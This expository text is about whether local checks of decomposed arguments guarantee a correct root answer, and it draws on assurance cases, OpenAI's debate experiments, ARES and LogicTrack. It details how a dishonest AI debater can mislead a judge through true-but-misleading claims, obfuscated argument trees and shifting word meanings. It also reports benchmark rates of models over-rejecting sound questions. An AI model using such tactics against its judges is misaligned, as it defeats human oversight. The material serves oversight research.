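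A side-claim can also fail when no part has been left out. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a newly installed light. The argument that the light is OK has three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a side-claim that these are the only cases to consider. A reviewer objects that all three might work today and fail soon afterwards. The solution is to change the root to claim that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time, and then to add a branch about the future. Assurance 2.0 also lets engineers leave a gap open as a "residual risk" if they can justify tolerating it. That may be sensible, but the subclaims then no longer guarantee the root.

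Another option is to claim less. If there are 7 odd primes up to 20, then there must be at least 7 primes up to 20, with no further premise needed. That weaker answer is enough if the next step asks whether there are more than five, but it doesn't determine whether the total is even.

Software can check only part of a decomposition. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool, Clarissa/ASCE, checks that every claim in a tree rests on other claims, on evidence or on a declared assumption. It doesn't interpret the claims, so people have to judge whether the subclaims imply the parent. The tool treats every step as sound unless someone attaches an objection, so it can't distinguish a step that reviewers have approved from one that nobody has looked at. Even careful reviewers can miss a gap, as Ought's judges sometimes did when they evaluated arguments one step at a time.

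### Misleading implications in debate

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI, each debater supported an answer with several claims, and the next round focused on one disputed claim. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making only true claims that together suggested a false answer. In the primes example, he might claim that there are 7 odd primes up to 20 and that nearly all primes are odd, and conclude that there are 7 primes. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but either claim she disputes will turn out to be true.

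Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of misleading implications. To address it, they added another question to every round: given the questions and answers so far, which overall answer is better? The honest debater can then dispute the answer to that question, and the next round will be about whether the claims support the answer 7. She only has to mention 2. The extra question serves much the same purpose as an implication statement.

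Asking a judge which answer is better is a weaker test than implication, because one answer can be better supported than another without following from the claims made for it. Barnes and Christiano chose to compare answers because it is often unclear whether a claim counts as true. The comparison may be enough to reward honest debaters, but it doesn't make the steps valid.

The remedy also doesn't help when a step is valid but nobody knows which of its premises is false. Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. He picks a statement, A, that as far as anyone can tell is equally likely to be true or false. He then asserts "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these premises must be false. It is the implication if A is true, and A itself otherwise.

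He then splits each of these two claims again. To defend A, he picks another uncertain statement, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that implication is true, then so is A". Together these imply A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. He can split "if A, then F" and every later claim the same way, using a new statement each time. Each round doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Every step in the tree is valid, so checking the steps never reveals the problem, and a judge who checks one leaf at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

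### ARES: premises that have already passed

AI models usually write out their reasoning as a chain of claims that depend on earlier ones, so the same question arises at every step. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) begins with an example in which a model has to solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, multiplies out incorrectly to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The last step follows from the one before it, so a second model asked to judge the whole solution may accept it, although the correct answer is 14.

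Their method, ARES, tries to prevent this by using a claim as a premise only after finding it sound. It goes through the chain in order and asks a language model how likely it is that the accepted premises imply each claim. If the score is 0.8, ARES adds the claim to the premises with a probability of 80%. It repeats this process many times, so a doubtful claim counts as a premise in some runs but not others, and averages the scores.

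The guarantee in the paper's title concerns these averages. For a chain of ten derived claims, 265 runs are enough to bring every average within 0.1 of its exact value, with 90% probability. But the guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. If the language model classifies a bad step as good, more runs will only estimate the wrong score more precisely.

The scores also don't show whether a step implies its conclusion or only strongly supports it. In one of You and colleagues' examples, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the pavement as the sun sets. A model might score the claim that she is going for an evening run at 0.85. That seems reasonable as a measure of plausibility, but the step isn't valid, since she could be going to the gym.

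ARES works best when one mistake leads to others. In their artificial logic puzzles, You and colleagues removed a rule that the reasoning needed. In one puzzle, the reasoning chain uses a nonexistent rule to derive a symbol, then correctly applies a real rule to that symbol. A simpler checker that accepted all earlier claims as premises gave the last step a perfect score, while ARES gave it zero. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES scored at least 89% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

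ARES had little or no advantage on more natural reasoning. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 70.8% on one benchmark, against 69.9% for the simpler checker, and 64.0% on another, against 64.3% for a model that judged the whole solution at once. You et al. explain that mistakes in these datasets don't propagate as much, and that annotators didn't always mark the ones that did. With Qwen3-4B, ARES did worse than a simpler method on three of the four benchmarks. It also assumes that the facts given at the start are true and that someone has already split the reasoning into claims, so it can't locate a mistake within a single claim.

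### LogicTrack: translating steps into logic

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver, rather than a model, to check whether one claim follows from others. It requires the reasoning model to divide each step into context, explanation and conclusion. The context consists of facts given in the problem and earlier conclusions that passed this check. The explanation contains whatever else the step relies on, such as "a father is a parent". Writing out the explanation applies the missing-premise repair at every step.

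A model then translates the context, explanation and conclusion into formal logic. The solver tests whether the context and explanation could be true while the conclusion is false. If they couldn't, the conclusion follows. If the step scores too low, the reasoning model gets a short description of what went wrong and tries again from that point.

The solver can't verify that the added premises are true, so LogicTrack uses a judge to assess whether they come from the original problem or are acceptable common sense. The system also makes sure that the premises don't contradict one another, because contradictory premises imply everything and the solver would then accept any conclusion.

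Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across the eight sets rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The average share of problems it answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. So even with the solver's help, the model often reached a correct answer through at least one step the solver had not verified.

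With Gemini 2.5, the share of unverified steps fell from 76% to 28% on one set of logic problems, but it rose on three of the eight sets. On questions about tax law, it rose from 55% to 68%.

A step can also pass without a proof. When the solver can't decide either way, LogicTrack gives the step partial credit, because the problem may be too hard for the solver. The check also depends on an accurate translation. If a model turned "nearly all primes are odd" into "all primes are odd", the solver would correctly prove that there are 7 primes up to 20. The judge might catch the false premise, but it can make mistakes too. Proof assistants such as Lean don't need each step translated, because the whole argument is in a formal language from the start.

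Hu and colleagues also tested the premise check and the solver separately on the tax-law questions. The premise check alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60% to 71%, but the share of unverified steps also rose, from 33% to 37%. The solver alone raised accuracy to 73% and cut the share of unverified steps to 16%. Better premises evidently helped the model find correct answers without making its steps more likely to pass the solver.

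Finally, they trained smaller models on records of LogicTrack's failed and corrected steps, to see whether the models could learn to do without the solver. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 57% when it used the solver without the training. But when they weighted each correct answer by the share of its steps that the solver could verify, the trained model scored 39%, compared with 47% with the solver.

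## Subquestions that have one correct answer

Suppose someone wants to know how many primes there are and splits the question into "What is the largest prime?" and "How many primes are there up to that number?" A careless answerer gives 97 for the first. There are 25 primes up to 97, so the top-level answer is 25. The step is valid, so someone who checked only that step would accept it. But Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, so no number correctly answers the first question.

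The induction depends on every question in the tree being well-posed, meaning that its assumptions are true and it has exactly one correct answer. A question is not well-posed if it assumes something false, has several correct answers, or calls for a judgement that people have no agreed standard for making.

### Questions that assume something false

A presupposition is something taken for granted in asking a question. "Is the King of France bald?" presupposes that France has a king. "Yes" is clearly not a correct answer, but "no" suggests that he has hair. Bertrand Russell thought the statement "The King of France is bald" was false, because part of its meaning is that France has a king, while P. F. Strawson thought it was neither true nor false. If a tree allows only "yes" and "no", nobody can check whether "no" is correct at this leaf without siding with one of these views.

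False presuppositions are easy to miss. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) points out that a presupposition presents its content as shared knowledge, which distracts people from asking whether it is true. Local checks make this worse because the person answering a subquestion may assume that whoever wrote it had good reason to ask it, and the person checking the step may assume that the answerer would have objected to a false presupposition.

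### How often language models answer anyway

Language models often answer questions that assume something false without challenging the assumption. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article citing evidence for the claim. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five wordings, and 37% to 70% with the strongest wording.

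Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only about 2 to 11 percentage points, and it made the models more likely to take a firm position, whether right or wrong. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of those cases, it then made small errors while gathering supporting evidence and built its later steps on those errors.

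Newer models have the same problem. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations, such as one for a book with type larger than 12 point when the available data didn't include type sizes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each noticed the fault 58% to 60% of the time, and usually identified it correctly when they did.

How often models challenge a flawed question depends heavily on the model and the test. BullshitBench is a set of 100 nonsensical questions phrased in real technical terms. Arena, a site that compares AI models, found that the share of clear rejections on it ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share, but it was also one of the three models grading the responses. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview dealt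 honestly with 80% of false premises and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with 57%.

A model that misses false premises may still be very good at recognising sound questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an on-device language model that made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises but refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary ones.

### Allowing "the question is faulty" as an answer

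One repair is to accept "the question is faulty" as an answer. It is then the correct answer to "What is the largest prime?", so the induction can start again from that leaf. But every step above the leaf then needs a rule for handling that answer. Sometimes the parent can use it directly, as when it follows from there being primes but no largest one that there are infinitely many. More often, the person at the parent node has to ask something else or return "faulty" too, so a single mistaken rejection can reach the root.

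The new answer also lets a dishonest debater easily avoid a difficult question. To prevent this, we can require anyone who rejects a question to name the assumption they think is false, so that others can check it. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) does this in a test for AI search agents. It places a false premise late in a chain of questions, after several sound ones, and requires an agent that doesn't answer to name that premise as the reason.

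Models often reject sound questions by mistake. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several methods for getting models to reject faulty questions. Many of these use a small decomposition tree, in which the model lists the question's presuppositions, checks each one and then answers. The methods that caught more faulty questions also tended to reject more sound ones, because the models rejected whatever they couldn't verify. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, without any documents, rejected 93% of false presuppositions but also 67% of true ones.

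Wang and colleagues estimated that only about 13% of the questions people ask chatbots contain a false presupposition. Given 100 questions with one presupposition each, 13 of them false, the model with the error rates above would rightly reject about 12 and wrongly reject about 58. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% estimate, simply asking a model to answer the question scored best.

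That may be the right choice for a chatbot, but recursive evaluation has different requirements. A model that wrongly rejects a sound question will usually leave the tree without an answer, whereas one that answers a faulty question may lead the tree to produce a wrong answer that has passed every check.

### Questions with several correct answers

"Which prime is nearest to 9?" has two correct answers, because 7 and 11 are both 2 away. Suppose this question appears in two branches of a tree, and a parent subtracts one answer from the other. The result should be 0, since the parent is meant to subtract a number from itself. But if one branch returns 11 and the other returns 7, the result is 4, even though both answers and the subtraction are correct.

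This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the step isn't valid. Its result can be 0, 4 or −4, depending on which primes the two branches return, and only 0 is correct. A checker who assumes there is only one nearest prime may wrongly accept the subtraction. A subquestion can safely have several correct answers if the step works with any of them. For example, either 7 or 11 shows that there is a prime within 3 of 9.

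Repeating the question doesn't help either. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), several models carry out each small task and the system takes the most common answer. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. But the method assumes that each task's input determines a single correct output. If each model is equally likely to output 7 or 11, the majority answer is equally likely to be either, and two separate votes will disagree half the time however many models take part. Patel and colleagues include summarisation among the tasks their system can handle, but most documents have more than one good summary.

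A tie-breaking rule fixes the example of the prime nearest to 9. If the question adds "and if two are equally near, give the smaller", both branches return 7 and the subtraction gives 0. The question has to state the rule, because someone answering one leaf in isolation has no other way to know it. The rule can also determine the root's answer. If the root asks whether the prime nearest to 9 is less than 9, the answer is yes only because of the rule.

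Someone also has to notice the tie before writing a rule for it. The models in RPCBench were worst at detecting requests that left out information needed to choose one recommendation.

We could instead ask for every correct answer. Both branches would then return 7 and 11, but a parent that subtracted every pair would get −4, 0 and 4, because the lists don't show that both branches must use the same prime. Asking the question once and sending the answer to both branches avoids this, but someone has to recognise that the two branches need the same answer, which a person looking at only one branch can't do.

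### Judgements without an agreed standard

Maria and a friend could agree on every fact about her room in Bali and still disagree about whether £600 is a fair price for it. They could define a fair price as one at or below the average for similar rooms nearby. The question would then have a definite answer, but it might no longer be the question Maria cared about.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how a person can check an AI system's claim through a series of small challenges. They consider only statements that are definitely true or false. In their main example, a conference organiser checks whether the schedule has any conflicts. Their model would not cover whether the schedule is good, although the organiser presumably wants to know that too.

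Even physics problems can be unclear. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, the debaters were sometimes unsure which assumptions a problem allowed and therefore which answer was correct. To keep the debates from turning into arguments about wording, Barnes and Christiano appointed a question-definer, a separate person who rules on what the original problem means. The question-definer sees the debaters' questions about the wording but not the debate itself, so they can't easily choose an interpretation to help one side. They can read other problems from the same set to see which simplifications are usual, but not the answer to the one being debated.

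Being the question-definer takes up someone's time, and the debate's conclusions apply only to the interpretation that person chose. The role would also be much harder to fill for a whole tree, because a tree with 1,000 nodes has 1,000 questions that might need interpreting, and the interpretations would have to be consistent with one another.

### Whether "better" passes up a tree

Judges can avoid some of these disputes by comparing two answers, as they did in Barnes and Christiano's debates. "France has no king" is a better answer than "no", whether Russell or Strawson was right. Maria may also be able to say which of two rooms is better value without defining a fair price.

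A better answer can still be wrong, though, and better answers to the subquestions may lead to a worse answer at the root. Suppose Alice and Bob both count the primes up to 20 by adding the counts for two ranges:

| | 1 to 10 | 11 to 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Bob | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Bob's first count is better than Alice's and their second counts are the same, but her total is correct and his isn't. So a better count can lead to a worse total, even though correct counts always add up to a correct one.

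The induction can work with "best" in place of "correct", but only if the best answers to the subquestions lead to the best answer to the parent question at every step. Barnes and Christiano's rules require a debater's answers to the subquestions to together imply that their answer to the parent question is best, and someone has to check this separately at each step. The check is easy in some cases. For example, if Alice and Bob sometimes missed primes but never counted a number that wasn't prime, closer counts for both ranges would always give a closer total. The induction also works if one of the answers at every node is correct and the judge always prefers it, but then the judge is identifying the correct answer.

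Sometimes a subquestion has no best answer. If Maria prefers whichever room is better on at least two of price, location and quiet, she might prefer room A to room B, B to C, and C to A. The room she chooses would then depend on the order in which she compared them.

Probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose the evidence supports a claim with 98% probability, and an honest debater says so, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim will be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater's figure will look better. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters with a rule that heavily penalises misplaced confidence. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to what actually happened, the honest debater does better on average, scoring about −0.10 compared with −0.18 for the dishonest one.

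### Correctness as what an ideal tree of people would say

We could also avoid the problem by defining the correct answer as whatever people would conclude under ideal conditions. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, some formal analyses of debate describe a task as a computation that occasionally requires a human judgement, and treat those judgements as defining what is correct. For a whole tree, the correct answer to a question would then be the one that HCH, or a similar arrangement of idealised people, would give.

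Let H stand for the way an idealised person answers questions. The correct answer to a leaf question q is then H(q), the answer that this person would give. If q has subquestions q₁ to qₖ with correct answers A(q₁) to A(qₖ), its own correct answer is

A(q) = H(q, A(q₁), …, A(qₖ)).

In other words, it is what the person would say after seeing the correct answers to the subquestions.

Suppose a real tree has the same questions as the ideal tree, and local checks confirm that each answer is the one the idealised person would give based on the answers directly below it. The leaf answers then match those in the ideal tree. If the answers to q₁ to qₖ match, the answer to q must match too, so by induction the root answers match.

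This result is useful because it lets people trust a computation far too large for any of them to follow. But it shows only that the real tree reproduces the ideal one, not that the ideal one is right. If the idealised person thinks that 1 is a prime, the "correct" number of primes up to 20 is 9 instead of 8. To show that the root answer is true, we would also have to show that the person gives true answers to leaf questions and never draws a false conclusion from true answers. These are the original theorem's assumptions about leaves and steps.

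The definition does not automatically give every question one answer either. A real person might answer 7 today and 11 tomorrow, so the idealised person must always give the same answer to the same question. Someone also has to choose whose judgement H represents and how to split each question, since different choices could make different answers correct.

For some questions, it is natural to define the correct answer as what a person would say after thinking it over. If a leaf question is whether Maria would rather save £100 or have a quieter room, there is no better standard than her considered answer. But whether the trip will cost less than £2,000 doesn't depend on her opinion.

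## Keeping the meaning of words the same from level to level

A phrase can mean one thing to the person who checks a claim and another to the person who relies on it, so both can answer correctly while answering different questions. This equivocation breaks line 3 of the induction, which treats the answer established at one level and the answer used at the level above as the same claim.

### Counting 5 twice

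Someone claims there are five primes up to 10, and splits this into the claims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. One person checks the first claim and finds 2, 3 and 5. Another checks the second and finds 5 and 7. A third person checks the split, sees that the two ranges cover everything up to 10, and adds three and two to get five. All three checks pass, but both counts include 5, so there are only four primes up to 10.

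The problem is the word "between", which can include the 5 or leave it out:

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in the range? | Can we add the two counts? |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10, including 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, 5 would count twice |
| Above 5 and up to 10 | No, only 7 | Yes |

One check fails under either meaning. The tree passes only because the two checkers have different meanings in mind.

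Suppose someone argues for a false claim Y by saying that X is true and that X implies Y. X can mean either X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, or X₂, which implies Y but is false. A checker who looks only at "X" can accept it by reading it as X₁, while a checker who looks only at "X implies Y" can accept it by reading X as X₂. No single reading passes both checks, because Y would then be true. Writing out the implication doesn't help, since it contains the same ambiguous phrase.

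*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, describes this pattern and uses a version of the primes example. It compares the pattern to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim but, when challenged, says they only meant a modest one.

### The iceberg debate

The same researchers ran into the problem in debates about physics puzzles. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower, so its displacement increases and the tub overflows.

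An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside, and a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. Air weighs almost nothing, so letting it out barely changes the total.

To see where the argument goes wrong, suppose the iceberg at first displaces 10 litres, with 8 litres of ice and 2 litres of air below the waterline. The air escapes, water fills the hole, and the iceberg sinks until 10 litres of ice are below the waterline. The ice now displaces 10 litres instead of 8, but the ice and air together displaced 10 litres all along. "Its displacement goes up" is therefore true of the ice alone, which doesn't imply that any water spills. A full tub would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't.

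The dishonest debater could defend whichever half of the argument his opponent attacked. The honest debater could try to explain that he was relying on the total displacement in one place and defending only the ice's displacement in another. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked, but not reliably. Arguments could have at most 250 characters, and the researchers wanted judges to decide within 10 minutes.

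They couldn't tell judges to rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously either, because honest debaters did too. "The displacement due to the iceberg" might mean the volume below the waterline or the displacement caused by the iceberg's weight. Even "weight" could reasonably mean mass times gravity or the downward force the iceberg exerts, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys it up.

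### Why separate checkers miss the change

Nobody can check "it is even" without knowing what "it" refers to, and that may depend on a sentence three levels up the tree. A checker who sees only the statement has to guess, and will naturally choose a reading that makes sense locally. Barnes and colleagues expected this problem wherever people break a large question into small pieces, because each piece loses the context around it.

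The meaning of a word can change between levels without anyone being dishonest. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studied FActScore, a widely used measure that splits a text into short facts, checks each one separately and reports the share that the source supports. When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, combined the birth date of one Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936, with the death date of another, an American football coach who died in 1970. The biography scored 100% because Wikipedia supported every fact in it, although it described a man who never existed.

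Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. Their revised measure groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against a single person's page. When human annotators did the grouping, biographies by two open models scored 8% to 16% lower than they had on FActScore. One biography that mixed up three people called John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%.

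This repair works by undoing part of the decomposition. Someone has to read the whole biography to see which facts appear to be about the same person, so the check is no longer entirely local.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues' own remedy was to let a debater question an earlier version of their opponent. It works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
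2. The opponent asks the copy what the statement means. The copy knows only what the debater knew when making it, so it can't tell which part of the argument the opponent will dispute.
3. The opponent disputes whichever part fails under the meaning that the copy gave.
4. If the debater later switches to another meaning, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. It replies that the range is above 5 and up to and including 10. She then disputes the claim that this range contains two primes, and wins because the only prime in it is 7. If the copy had included 5, she would have disputed the addition instead.

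In the iceberg debate, she asks whether "displacement" covers only the ice or also the air. If it covers only the ice, she disputes the conclusion that water will spill. If it covers both, she disputes the claim that the displacement goes up, since the air escapes rather than sinking with the ice.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it. Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters long. A debater may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer they like. So if a dishonest debater's copies give varying answers, his opponent will probably find a contradiction to show the judge.

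Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and Christiano suggest using a teammate instead. The teammate sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers questions about it, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. Debaters could also rewind the debate whenever an answer surprises the other side. This requires some good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep rewinding forever.

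### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They modelled the judge as an algorithm limited to polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, n, such as n² or n³.

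If both debaters play optimally, this judge can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Ordinary debate can't go further, because a computer could work out who wins by searching through all possible debates one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript. The judge trusts the answer on the assumption that the AI systems are playing optimally, as *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains, and doesn't have to be able to verify it.

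Cross-examination extends this to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, or roughly 2ⁿ steps for a question of length n. The proof can be exponentially long, so the judge could never read it. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* argues that a form of iterated amplification reaches EXP, which lies between these two classes and contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

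Barnes and colleagues illustrate the gain with a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose state (everything in its memory) is too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater says that the program starts in state A, is in state B halfway through and ends in state C, but C is wrong.

If the states were short, the honest debater could find the mistake as Bob did when he challenged Alice's count of the primes, by halving the disputed stretch in each round. For n = 40, the program runs for about a trillion steps, but the debate takes only 40 rounds.

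When the states are too long to read, the debaters can only describe them, and each description fits many possible states. After a few rounds, the descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Many exact middle states may fit the start and many may fit the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater knows that something is wrong, but whichever half she attacks, her opponent can choose a middle state that makes that half correct. The same problem arises in the iceberg debate, but here there are far more readings to choose from.

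Cross-examination takes away this choice. The honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, saved at the start, about any detail of the computation, such as the seventh bit of the state at step 500. The copy doesn't know which steps are in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer to them. If it has a usual answer to every such question, those answers together form a complete, though unwritten, record of the computation. The record ends in the wrong state, so it must contain a faulty step, and the honest debater can find that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search.

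Only a few bits matter in a single step, so the judge can read them. If the dishonest debater stands by the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If he changes one of the bits, the honest debater quotes the copy's earlier answer. If the copy has no usual answer to some question, the honest debater can ask it repeatedly until two answers conflict.

This argument assumes that the debaters can handle exponentially large objects and that each knows everything the other knows. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions about problems in MA, a much smaller class. These are problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a judge can check quickly using random choices. Even after cross-examination forces a debater to say what a long argument means, the opponent may still lack the computing power to find the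 flaw in it.

Later theory drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which the honest debater needs only a little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large the problem is. The forms of debate that UK AISI wants complexity theorists to improve include this protocol and cross-examination.

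### Evasive answers

Barnes and colleagues feared that a dishonest debater might avoid saying anything specific enough to attack or contradict. When asked whether a claim is true, he might reply that "the claim is framed in the wrong way". They answered that he then couldn't rely on the claim, because his opponent could show the judge that he had refused to commit to it. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

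Their answer works well when the argument clearly depends on the claim. But some questions, like the one about the King of France, really are badly framed, so a judge can't treat every reply that says so as evasion.

Cross-examination could also make an honest debater look inconsistent. In a discussion of the writeup, one reader pointed out that a debater might ask a question so obscure that two honest copies would answer it differently. Another noted that one copy might say "dog" and the other "canine", so someone has to judge whether the difference in wording matters. But comparing two short answers is much easier than following an ambiguous phrase through a whole argument.

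Training may also be a problem. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, but its saved copies have to agree with one another, and the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues thought that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. If so, the debaters' behaviour might never settle, and we could infer little about it from an argument about optimal play.

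### Shared definitions

People can agree on a word's meaning in advance instead of asking what it meant. If everyone working on the primes tree knows that "between a and b" means greater than a and at most b, the person who checks the second range will find only 7 and reject the claim.

Defining terms in advance takes little effort when an argument depends mainly on a few of them. In the iceberg debate, though, someone would have had to foresee that "iceberg", "displacement" and "weight" all needed definitions, and fit those definitions into an argument of 250 characters. The words in a definition can also be ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano's question-definer avoids some of these problems by answering questions as they come up, but only questions about the wording of the original problem.

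*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports on 200 debates in which one debater had to defend a fixed true statement and the other a fixed false one. Without fixed statements, two models trained to be truthful might have drifted towards the same position and differed only in wording. The statements settled what the debaters disagreed about, but they didn't define the terms used in their arguments.

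Repeating the exact words doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. Barnes and colleagues let debaters label a piece of text and refer to it by that label, and the judge could trust that the label always stood for the same text. This saves space and prevents misquotation. But if the label (3) stands for "the iceberg's displacement increases", it is as ambiguous as that sentence.

### Passing context down

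Another remedy is to put the missing context into each subquestion. If Maria had asked her friend for the price of "a return flight to Bali in March", the one-way fare would have been a wrong answer to her question.

Many fact-checking systems do this automatically. Claimify, the system in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), might expand "John has called for peace" to "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark words that the system inferred from the surrounding text, so the checker can treat them as less reliable. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model can instead report that a sentence can't be made to stand alone, which is safer than guessing but leaves a gap in the tree.

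Extra context also gives the checker more to verify. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses the example of Ann Jansson, who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A Swedish footballer has the same name, so the name alone doesn't show which one a claim is about. Adding "the Swedish footballer" settles this. If her birth date and club are added as well, a document fully supports the claim only if it includes those details, and most documents about her won't. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend adding only enough to identify the subject, and choosing details that sources are likely to include.

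Added context can also hide where a mistake is. Suppose a system expands "The album was released in 2018" to "The compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the date but doesn't show the album is a compilation, a checker will reject the whole claim, including the correct date. Gunjal and Durrett tested two ways of adding context to claims from ChatGPT's answers, and estimated that, on average, 6% of claims could have this problem. If the problem affected claims independently, about 60% of answers with 15 claims would contain at least one such claim.

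A system can also leave the pieces short and show the checker the text they came from. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a fact-checker that splits a claim into parts such as who, what and when, finds evidence for each part, and scores that evidence against the full claim. This restores the meaning without rewriting the pieces, but every checker has to read more. In a tall tree, the context that fixes a word's meaning could be many levels up, and a checker who had to read all of it would no longer be making a local check.

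For everyday questions, adding a few clarifying words to the subquestion is probably the best of these remedies, because it takes little work and doesn't need an opponent. But whoever writes the subquestion has to notice that it is ambiguous, which is hard for someone who has only one meaning in mind.

### Using a formal language

A formal language fixes the meaning of every symbol by rule. Anyone who writes "p is between 5 and 10" in mathematical notation has to choose between 5 < p and 5 ≤ p. They therefore have to decide whether 5 is included, the question that exposed the false prime count, before they can state the claim.

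Small changes of wording can break an argument in ordinary language. *LGMT* (2026), which tests language models' reasoning by rephrasing problems, gives the example of inferring "I own a car" from "My car has four wheels". If we replace "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. LGMT therefore translates each problem into formal logic, rewrites it using rules that preserve its meaning, and translates the result back into English. The meaning can still change in that last translation.

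Formalising a decomposition tree has a similar main drawback. The formal steps can all be correct while the formal root differs in meaning from the question someone wanted answered. Some questions, such as whether Maria's room is fairly priced, need an agreed standard before anyone can formalise them.

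## Trees that come to an end

Suppose someone says that there are nine primes up to 20 because there are nine primes up to 20. This step is valid, since the parent answer must be correct if the child answer is. They can defend the child the same way, and its child after that, without making an invalid step. Someone else can defend the correct answer, eight, with the same kind of chain. Valid steps give us no reason to prefer one answer to the other if neither chain reaches a leaf.

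Aristotle objected in the *Posterior Analytics* that circular proof is "an easy way of proving anything", however many terms the circle has.

### Loops between questions

Nobody would be fooled by "nine because nine", but a loop is harder to notice when it passes through a second question:

- There are nine primes up to 20, because there are four up to 10 and five from 11 to 20.
- There are five primes from 11 to 20, because there are nine up to 20 and four of those are up to 10.

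Both steps are valid, since 4 + 5 = 9 and 9 − 4 = 5. The only leaf, that there are four primes up to 10, is correct. But the root is wrong, because there are only four primes from 11 to 20.

Someone who checks either step on its own will find nothing wrong with it. To notice the loop, they have to know which questions lie above the one they are checking. Software can easily detect a repeated question if the wording is the same, but it may miss a reworded one, such as "How many primes are in the second half of the range?"

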